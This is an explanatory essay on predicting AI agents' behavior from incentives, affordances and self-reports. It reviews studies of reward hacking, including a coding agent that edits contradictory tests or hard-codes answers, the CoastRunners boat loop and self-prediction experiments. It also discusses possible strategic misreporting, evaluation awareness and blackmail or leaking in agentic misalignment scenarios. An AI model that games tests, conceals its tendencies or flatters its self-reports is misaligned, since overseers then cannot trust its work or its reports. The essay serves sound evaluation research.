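# Predicting what AI agents will do: incentives and affordances compared with self-reports

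## Two ways to forecast what an agent will do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps using tools such as a terminal, files or a browser. People who build agents, test them or connect them to real systems need to predict roughly what the agents will do, especially when breaking a rule would help finish the task. One way is to ask the model what it values or how it would act. Another is to look instead at what its training and task reward, what its tools let it do, and what it is short of.

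Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that rounds prices. The specification requires half a cent to round up, but one of the tests passes only if half a cent rounds down, so no program can satisfy both. The agent's instructions state that the company will accept the work only when all the tests pass. The agent could stop and report the conflict, edit the test, or write code that recognizes the test's one input and returns the answer the test requires.

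One forecaster describes this situation to the model in a chat window and asks whether it would cheat. The model answers that it would report the conflict and leave the tests alone, so the forecaster predicts an honest report. A second forecaster, without consulting the model, predicts tampering because acceptance depends only on the tests, the agent has permission to edit the test file, and it has two of its ten attempts left.

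Researchers have built experiments around contradictory tests of this kind, and a computer can sometimes prove that the contradiction exists. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes an executable specification from the task description, without seeing the tests, while another translates the tests into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Where the two conflict, the computer proves that any code agreeing with the specification must fail a test. (The specification is itself a model's reading of the task, so the proof is only as good as that reading.)

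Both forecasters have a gap in their reasoning. The chat answer is good evidence only if the model can tell how it would behave, answers candidly, and would still behave that way forty steps into a job. The list of circumstances shows that the agent can tamper and has an incentive to, but agents and people don't do many of the things they could benefit from doing. Most of the evidence on how much each gap matters in practice dates from 2025 and 2026.

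### The terms

A self-report is what a model says about its own values, tendencies or future actions. Some self-reports are stated values, the principles or priorities a model endorses when asked. Others predict a single act, such as "I would report the conflict." In either case, the question usually goes to the model alone, which is only one part of the agent whose behavior is being forecast. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, also counts the planner, the tools, the memory and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as parts of the agent.

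Both forecasters are trying to estimate a propensity, which is how often a model takes an action when it could do otherwise. Capability is whether the model can take the action at all. Any competent coding agent can edit a test file, but we can't infer from this how often it will. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that some failures come from propensities that distort a system's decisions rather than from a lack of ability. The two also need different measurements, because more capability is generally better, whereas a propensity such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong for the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore scores a model's answers against an interval with a lower and an upper bound.

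An incentive is a feature of training or of the task that gives one action a higher reward than another. Mentioning a goal in the prompt may not be enough to change behavior. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of language models in six tasks, distinguishes incentives that change the payoffs, such as an expected penalty in a bargaining game, from verbal ones that restate an objective the agent already has. In the four tasks with only verbal incentives, behavior hardly changed. This suggests that the forecaster in the rounding case should check whether anything actually rejects work with a failing test, rather than rely on the warning in the instructions.

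An affordance is an action that the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings make possible, whether or not anyone has allowed it. The term comes from the psychology of perception. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, James J. Gibson explains that he made up the noun for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Affordances depend on the animal. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between children and adults, and a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. An object can also have several uses. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Similarly, write access to a folder lets an agent repair its code and, if the tests are in the same folder, rewrite them.

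*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the term "affordance" to AI systems, with examples such as accessing the internet, running code and prompting other AI systems. It notes that a developer who has to grant an affordance can still narrow it by limiting permissions. Making the test file read-only, for example, would block one of the two ways to cheat in the rounding case, but the agent could still write code that recognizes the awkward input.

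A resource constraint is a limit on an agent's time, money, computing power, attempts or context (the text a model can take into account at once). *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can write reliable checks from a specification, limits each agent to 80 model calls per task. An agent has far fewer ways to finish honestly at call 78 than at call 5, although its values are presumably the same.

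### Reward in training and incentives in the task

"Reward" is a confusing word here because people use it both for a number in the training process and, loosely, for whatever an agent stands to gain. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the training reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. The model need never receive the training reward as input.

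During a test or in deployment, the model usually receives no reward. The task may have a score, but nothing uses it to adjust the parameters. Language-model agents ordinarily run without a reward signal, but some other agents need one to choose their actions. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) proposes a learned substitute that one class of these agents can use when the real signal is unavailable.

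Showing a language model its scores does not have the same effect as training it. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, giving them records of attempts with the reward for each. The models improved, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomized or removed the rewards.

The second forecaster in the rounding case has two separate arguments. The first, from the task, is that tampering would get this piece of work accepted. The second, from training, is that if earlier training scored the model on passing tests, it made whatever passed them more likely, including any tampering that the scoring rule failed to catch. This second argument does not require the model to have reward as its goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an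 agent" and that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives more weight to the possibility of reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because of what it believes its grader rewards. The two views lead to much the same forecast on tasks that resemble the training tasks. On unfamiliar tasks the forecasts differ, because a model acting from habit would carry on as before, while a reward-seeker would try to work out what the new grader checks.

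### The boat race

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the designer intended. The best-known example predates language-model agents. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

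Cases like this one encouraged people to predict an agent's behavior from its reward. The agent had no language, so it could not give a self-report, and the scoring rule and the position of the targets explained why it circled instead of racing: circling scored more points. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples and attributed them to misspecified tasks rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead, which someone who read the reward closely enough could have predicted.

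But the CoastRunners explanation came after the fact. The researchers knew how the game awarded points and still assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weaker algorithm might never find the loophole that a strong one exploits, so a forecast based on the reward also needs an estimate of the agent's capability. And the boat agent learned from one score in one game, while a language model comes to a coding task after much other training, some of it meant to discourage cheating.

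### Stated and actual conduct in people

Social scientists had already found a similar problem with people. In a study published in 1934, Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, so forecasts based on the replies would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

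*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a less famous experiment that is closer to the case of the coding agent. In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating and then let them score their own tests. Their stated attitudes had virtually no correlation with how much they cheated. In 1969, Wicker reviewed dozens of such studies and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions were "rarely above .30".

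LaPiere's result is weaker than it looks because, as Dillehay pointed out in 1973, the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who received the guests. This objection applies less to a language model, because the same trained network answers the question and does the work, though with different instructions and tools. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that readers have also misunderstood what LaPiere was criticizing. On their account, an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere showed that questionnaires failed to measure it. In AI terms, this is a gap between a propensity and a self-report.

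Later research was more favorable to self-reports. Ajzen and colleagues attribute the early failures to a mismatch in generality. General attitudes correlate with broad patterns of behavior but predict single acts badly, so predicting a specific act requires asking about that act. If this carries over to language models, which it may not, "Would you edit a test that contradicts the specification?" is a better question than "Do you value honesty?"

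Psychologists had a parallel dispute about character. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that behavior varies too much between situations for broad personality traits to be of much use, starting a debate that lasted more than two decades. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, critics of traits pointed out that their correlations with behavior seldom exceeded .30 or .40, and inferred that the situation must matter more. That didn't follow, because when Funder and Ozer recalculated the results of classic experiments on the power of situations, the effects were also about .40 or less. For example, being in a hurry had a correlation of −.39 with helping someone in distress. In a wide review, the typical effect of a situation was .21.

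The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived the case against character around the turn of the century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a distinction Doris drew that is useful for thinking about AI agents. A trait is stable if it shows up repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if it shows up across very different ones. Harman and Doris accepted stability but disputed consistency. An agent could likewise tamper with tests at a steady rate in one kind of coding task, and that rate could still be a poor guide to how it fills in expense reports.

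### Correlations, base rates and baselines

A correlation can range from −1 to +1. A positive one means that two quantities tend to rise together, and one near zero means that knowing the first helps little in predicting the second. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of either quantity. Suppose a model predicts that it will cheat in 1, 2 and 3 percent of runs under three sets of conditions, and the true rates are 20, 40 and 60 percent. The correlation is +1, but anyone who deployed the agent based on those predictions would find it cheating 20 times as often as they expected.

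W. W. Norton translates a correlation of .40 into predictions that are right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing (the conversion is 0.5 plus half the correlation). That is respectable for an outcome that happens about half the time, but much of what people fear from agents is rarer. A behavior's base rate is how often it occurs in the relevant class of cases, before one knows the details of a particular case. If agents tamper with tests in 5 percent of runs, a forecaster who always predicts "no tampering" will be right 95 percent of the time without learning anything about any agent.

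A forecast needs a baseline, a simple rival prediction that uses less information. A forecaster who cannot beat it has gained nothing from the extra information. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares a model's predictions about itself with its answers to the same question about capable AI agents in general. Another possible baseline is the cross-model average, which forecasts one model's behavior from the measured behavior of other models. Forecasts from incentives need a baseline too. Someone who predicts tampering whenever the test file is editable will look perceptive on a set of tasks where agents nearly always tamper, so they should be compared with a forecaster who knows only that overall rate.

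A forecaster can get a base rate by counting what agents have done, so past behavior is a third source for forecasts, alongside self-reports and circumstances. In the rounding case, a third forecaster would give the same agent a hundred tasks with a contradictory test and count how often it tampered. The count would reflect both whatever values the model has and the effect of its incentives, without separating the two. The problem that Harman and Doris raised about people also applies here, because a steady rate on a hundred test tasks may not hold once the agent has new tools, works on a live system or runs on a new version of the model. In those cases the forecaster needs a reason to think the old rate will hold or change, and has to ask the model or study its situation to find one.

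## Asking a model to predict its own behavior

When a model answers in a chat window that it would never edit a test, it may be using information that only it has, or it may be repeating what people have written about AI assistants in general. The answer would read the same either way. Blandfort and Pawar tried to distinguish the two by treating a model's statement about itself as a forecast. They measured how often each model did something, asked the model to predict that figure, and checked whether its prediction was any better than forecasts that didn't involve the model.

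### How the test works

The study uses nine evaluations. Five are short exchanges that measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees), choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, and lying under pressure. In the other four, the model works as an agent. Two use the same airline customer-service task, but one counts forbidden changes to bookings and the other counts hand-offs to human staff. The third, PropensityBench, puts agents under pressure to use a forbidden tool. The fourth uses Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

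The twelve model entries cover nine models. Six are small or mid-size. The other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were frontier models in mid-2026, and each appears twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

Every evaluation is divided into conditions, and each condition has a measured rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and the user then insists on a different option. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

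Fifteen methods predict these rates. Some put a question to the model about itself, others ask it about AI agents in general or hand the job to a different model, and a few rely only on measurements. A method's score is the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. If pᵢ is the predicted rate in condition i, yᵢ is the measured rate, and a bar marks an average over conditions, then

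r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Blandfort and Pawar calculated r for each model on each evaluation and averaged the results.

Even a perfect forecaster would score below +1, because the measured rates are noisy. A model that truly gives way 30 percent of the time will often come out at 20 or 40 percent over 20 questions. The researchers simulated pairs of fresh measurements from the observed rates, correlated the two sets, and took the square root to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score that someone who knew the true rates could expect. If the simulated measurements correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecast that scores 0.4 reaches half of it. The researchers dropped any pairing of a model and an evaluation if its ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model behaved identically in every condition.

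Another danger is picking the best of several prompt wordings after seeing the results. To avoid this, the researchers used one part of the conditions to choose the wordings and settings, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the other part, the frozen test split, once. Nine of the thirteen outcomes they had specified in advance came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

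### Why an answer of 0 percent ranks nothing

When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give way to a user who disputed a correct answer, it answered 0 percent for every subject. Each prediction equals the average, so in the formula above every pᵢ − p̄ is zero and r becomes zero divided by zero. They give such a forecast a score of 0.

This is a fair way to treat it. Llama's column of zeros doesn't rank the subjects, so a developer couldn't use it to learn where the model most needed a human check. The zeros could still be roughly right about the overall level, and across all the models, self-reports of sycophancy were on average only 8 percentage points too low.

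Other methods did rank the subjects. When Llama saw the exact questions and predicted its own reaction to each, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave way in each subject, calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's behavior at +0.37.

### The main results

The same pattern held across the nine evaluations:

| Forecast | Mean correlation with behavior |
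|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| Same question about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model asked in which of two situations it would be likelier to act | +0.22 |
| Model shown its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model shown that record | +0.28 |
| Model shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Exact items, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
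| Exact items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Model's behavior re-measured on invented scenarios | +0.14 |
| Cross-model average of measured behavior | +0.53 |

A model's plain self-report is close to useless for ranking. Showing the model the actual items makes its self-report moderately useful, although the typical forecast reached only 27 percent of its noise ceiling. The cross-model average reached 69 percent.

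The researchers computed this average for each condition, leaving out the target model and any version of it with the opposite reasoning setting. How well it works depends on how alike the models are. It scored +0.89 on the quiz that rewards wrong answers and +0.83 on accuracy, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, but −0.09 on the airline agent's forbidden changes. It also requires running the other models on the same conditions, and a person who can do that can often run the target model too. It is therefore most useful when the target is unavailable or expensive to test. Blandfort and Pawar treat it mainly as a measuring tool, not as a baseline that self-reports must beat.

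The cross-model average and the noise ceiling together give an estimate of how much there is for a model to know about itself. If r_pool is the cross-model average's correlation with a model's behavior and c is the noise ceiling, then 1 − (r_pool/c)² is the share of reliable variation that the other models' behavior leaves unexplained. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, that share is 44 percent. In the study, the shares ranged from about 4 percent for accuracy to about 97 percent for the airline agent's forbidden changes. Failing to predict accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, because there was hardly anything model-specific to predict. The airline result is stronger evidence against self-reports, because nearly all the variation was specific to the model and plain self-reports scored +0.01.

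### What the comparisons rule out

Each comparison removes one way a self-report could look better than it is. One asks the model about AI agents in general instead of about itself. If the model had been using private knowledge about itself, this change should have made the forecast worse, but it made no detectable difference when the model could see the exact items (+0.28 against +0.24). The model may still have been imagining itself, because the description it had read addressed it as "you". The researchers rewrote the description in the third person and again found no difference between the two questions.

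The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a target model's behavior better than the target's own answers did. This comparison is harder to interpret, because averaging smooths out individual mistakes and would give a group an edge even over a model that could predict itself fairly well. The more telling test scores each model's answers separately against every model's behavior. Answers scored +0.27 against the behavior of the model that gave them and +0.25 against that of other models, so models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves.

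A model's own record could be another source of self-knowledge if the model could learn more from it than an outsider could. In this comparison, the outsider, Claude Sonnet 4, did better than the models themselves, but it may simply be better at reading data. As a check, each of the six smaller models read every model's record. They predicted no better from their own records than from the others' (+0.24 against +0.25), so the useful information was in the record and was equally available to other models.

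Random variation in the answers can't explain the mismatch between predictions and behavior, since repeated answers agreed closely. But models may know the answer and not give it. To test for concealment, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply to them without revealing which ones. The predictions recovered this way had zero correlation with behavior. The experiment covered only the smaller models and four evaluations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

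Some concealment, or something that looks like it, does seem to occur. On the quiz that rewards wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would take the points 75 percent of the time. When the researchers explained that the test measured how often it chose a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to 0 and became less informative.

After allowing for the cross-model average, self-reports based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior, mostly from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. Plain self-reports added no detectable information beyond that average.

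### A flattering shift

Asking about "you" consistently made models' predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves above the generic agent, so they do not just give lower numbers whenever the question is about them.

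The wording may explain part of this, since "Would you?" prompts a statement of policy and "how often would a typical assistant?" prompts an estimate. When the researchers paired the two answers for each item, the model gave exactly 0 for itself and a higher figure for the generic agent in 27 percent of pairs. The reverse happened in 3 percent.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question when nobody can measure the behavior directly. Its answers are less biased on average than self-reports because they err in both directions and the errors partly cancel, but they are typically no closer to the truth. With the exact items in view, the average size of the error was 24 percentage points for the generic question and 23 for the self-report. On the quiz that rewards wrong answers, the plain generic question overstated the behavior by 31 points, while the plain self-report was nearly right.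 The cross-model average had a typical error of 18 points and almost no bias.

### Larger models and invented scenarios

Frontier models were not detectably better at this. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so there could still be a real improvement. Across the twelve entries, higher accuracy on MMLU tended to go with better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), though with so few entries this could be chance. The frontier models' answers fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, which suggests that any improvement was in predicting AI assistants generally.

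If a model can't describe its behavior, one alternative is to observe it in similar situations. GPT-5.5 reads a description of a condition and writes 25 scenarios, the target model plays each one twice, and a grader counts how often the target takes the action in question. This method takes far more model calls than asking and scored only +0.14. The invented scenarios apparently differ from the real test in ways that affect the model's behavior.

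The exception was the agentic misalignment scenarios, where the method scored +0.56, higher than any other. It did worse (+0.27) when GPT-5.5 could see the original scenarios, because GPT-5.5 then copied superficial details, such as the inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure behind the harmful choice. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the lethal scenario, although the harmful rate reached 85 percent in some of the original conditions. When GPT-5.5 had only a bare description, it wrote scenarios that went straight to the decision. This one result isn't enough to conclude that the method works for agents generally, especially as the method scored −0.05 on the airline agent's forbidden changes.

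### Limits of the study

Both the cross-model average and the estimate of how much is specific to each model depend on which models are in the pool. The average scored +0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on and +0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off. A new model trained in an unusual way could be even further from other models.

On the agentic tasks, "the exact items" included only the opening state, so the model had to predict the outcome of an airline episode that could run to 40 steps with a persistent customer. Its weak score there may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting long interactions, and not only a lack of self-knowledge. That difficulty doesn't explain the results in the agentic misalignment scenarios, where the models saw all the emails and still predicted close to 0 percent.

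The frontier models also behaved too uniformly on several agentic tasks to give a forecaster anything to rank. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in any of the ten PropensityBench test conditions. Every model in the study, GPT-5.5 included, had answered that it never would. For GPT-5.5 this was correct, at least in the runs that the researchers measured, yet the accurate denial earns no credit because the scoring drops that pairing. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "models' denials are false". A denial can't tell us which model is safe, because the safe and unsafe models gave the same one. (The good behavior itself might also be misleading. The researchers could not check for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested.)

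### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments have found self-knowledge, mostly of a different kind. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Looking Inward* that a model with private access to its own tendencies should predict itself better than another model can, even one trained on its behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's responses to various prompts. The models had to predict simple properties of a response: its second character, whether a number would be even, whether the model would pick the wealth-seeking option. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not close the gap. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly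 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

They then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. Afterward, its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, a shift that would not have happened if the model had been repeating a memorized self-description.

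The advantage had limits that matter for forecasting agents. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, the one property here that resembles the behaviors people worry about. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a user's challenge 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would do so 76.5 percent of the time.

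Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any special training generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting the fifth or tenth word of a reply and which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. Such an advantage may not involve introspection, because two models with different training may differ in other ways that make each a better predictor of itself (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025). The advantage is still useful to someone who only wants a forecast.

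Other researchers have tested whether a model can report a tendency it acquired in training. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and then asked them about the behavior. Models that had learned to write insecure code could produce descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure." According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to make such reports, models do so unreliably without that training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning likewise rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after corrective training. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code.

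These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because the two sets of results compare different things. A model's self-description can change when training changes its character without showing in which situations the model will misbehave. Questionnaires seem to have the same problem within a single model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that higher self-ratings sometimes went with less of the behavior. A developer might therefore reasonably ask a model about itself before and after fine-tuning and treat a sudden change as a warning, but an unchanged answer would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

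The most direct evidence of introspection concerns a model's internal state at the moment it is asked. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity inside Claude models as they processed a given word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern representing the word's concept. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, before it had written anything that could have revealed it. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

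Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such a test detects. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model toward a concept, without any tampering with the model's internal state. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, which suggests that they detected something unusual but not its source. The same experiment could not be run on the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Either way, noticing an odd internal state is very different from forecasting what an agent will do over forty steps.

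### One response and a rate across situations

Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because predicting one response is a different task from predicting a rate. When a model is asked whether its reply to a given prompt would start with a vowel, reading the prompt starts much of the computation that would produce the reply. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then identifies the property in question. This would explain why models fail to predict properties of long outputs, which they can't work out in a single internal pass.

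Now suppose we ask the model how often it edits a contradictory test. No single prompt contains the answer, because the rate depends on many tasks, on random variation between attempts, and on what the tools return along the way. The model would have to simulate all of this and count the edits, or have learned the rate as a fact. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar hypothesis, that the model's activity already represents its next response, but the rate of that response across situations exists only in how the whole network behaves.

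They tested whether training in one ability would produce the other. After the kind of training Binder and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. The score for its plain self-reports about rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three models from other families showed much the same pattern.

Another problem is that training a model directly on its own measured rates can change its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". All four improved, but fine-tuning adjusts the same network that produces the behavior, so the gap changed too. It shifted by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B, whose predictions then partly described the model as it was before training. Gemma-4-31B's gap shifted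 by only 0.05 and stayed close to the model's new self-description. Researchers can measure the behavior again and repeat the training, but each round may change the behavior again.

The shift also makes the benefits easy to overstate. After the fine-tuning, Llama's self-reports on the demographic bias evaluation improved by 0.22, but the cross-model average's forecasts of Llama also improved by 0.13, because the training had made Llama's behavior more typical. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore have come from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict. The training also didn't help broadly on other evaluations.

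Models can mispredict what would change their answer even to a single prompt. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an arithmetic problem that both solved correctly, then added a short misleading statement. Both models had predicted that the addition would make no difference, but GPT-5.5 switched to the wrong answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92 percent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Five samples give only a rough rate, but the prediction was clearly too high.

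Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' predictions of their own behavior, and some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. They doubt that the models gained private access to their own workings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits, and the skill extended to kinds of prompts not covered in training.

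A detail as specific as a parameter's name can change a model's behavior. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Three tools for reading the target model's internal activity did not help an outside model predict such effects. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the target model can check for an effect by making the edit and running the model.

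## Stated values and preferences compared with actions

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate the rate at which they would do something. People usually ask models vaguer questions, such as whether they value honesty, how cautious they are, or which of two outcomes they prefer. To predict behavior from the answers, they have to assume that a model that calls itself cautious will act cautiously. Researchers have tested this assumption, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the questions and what they count as an action.

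### How a consistency study works

Researchers typically start by eliciting a value, trait or preference from a model with a questionnaire or a series of choices. They then put the same model in a situation where that value, trait or preference should affect its behavior, and record what it does. Finally, they measure how well the model's responses agree with its actions, often with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares two orderings and ignores the distances between items.

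A high correlation means different things depending on what the researchers rank. If they rank models, the models whose self-reports are most cautious also act most cautiously, which would help someone choosing between them. If they rank causes, values or test conditions within one model, the correlation shows what that model favors or when its behavior changes, but not whether it is more cautious than other models. Most of the favorable results come from comparisons within a model.

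### A questionnaire written for language models

Many researchers have given models human personality tests, most often the Big Five, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Personality Illusion* reported that these scores did not reliably predict behavior. The tests may have been at fault, since extraversion, for example, may not describe any way in which language models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding unwanted disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users.

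Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of the questionnaire's 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, since the same five traits appeared in both halves of the data and each model's scores hardly changed from one run to the next.

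To observe behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could bring out the traits and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and model ratings agreed moderately well about how the 25 models differed (an average correlation of +0.51), so the models had real differences to predict.

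The self-reports hardly predicted the human ratings, with an average correlation of +0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to +0.18). The correlation was highest for verbosity (+0.40), followed by responsiveness (+0.18), boldness (+0.10), deference (−0.10) and guardedness (−0.14). Human ratings are noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

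Guardedness is the most informative failure, because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it much more guarded than average. The success with verbosity is limited too, since self-rated verbosity correlated at only +0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models, the figure for any single trait is uncertain (for verbosity, the interval runs from −0.18 to +0.70), though the low average across traits is less so.

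Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at +0.53 with ratings by language models but at only +0.18 with ratings by people, so a developer who used another model to check the questionnaire would have concluded that it worked. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, given the small number of models. The self-reports also varied with the form of the question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the first one (average correlation −0.07).

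### Asking about one specific act

Research on people suggests a reason for results like these. Icek Ajzen and colleagues argued that a general question about attitudes predicts a single act badly. Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, published in 1991, deals with specific acts. According to the theory, the most direct cause of a deliberate act is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the subjective norm (what the person thinks others expect) and perceived behavioral control (whether the person feels able to do it).

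A questionnaire based on the theory specifies the target, action, context and time of the behavior. A Big Five item asks people whether they see themselves as cautious, while an item based on the theory asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47, whereas correlations for broad traits seldom exceed 0.20.

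*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, a test of group pressure measured sycophancy, and a word-sorting test measured implicit bias. The honesty task measured how well calibrated the models' confidence was when they stated it in two stages. Each model went through 54 conditions, which varied the randomness of its output, its system prompt and which of two opposite policies the questionnaire asked about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The correlations are within each model, across these conditions.

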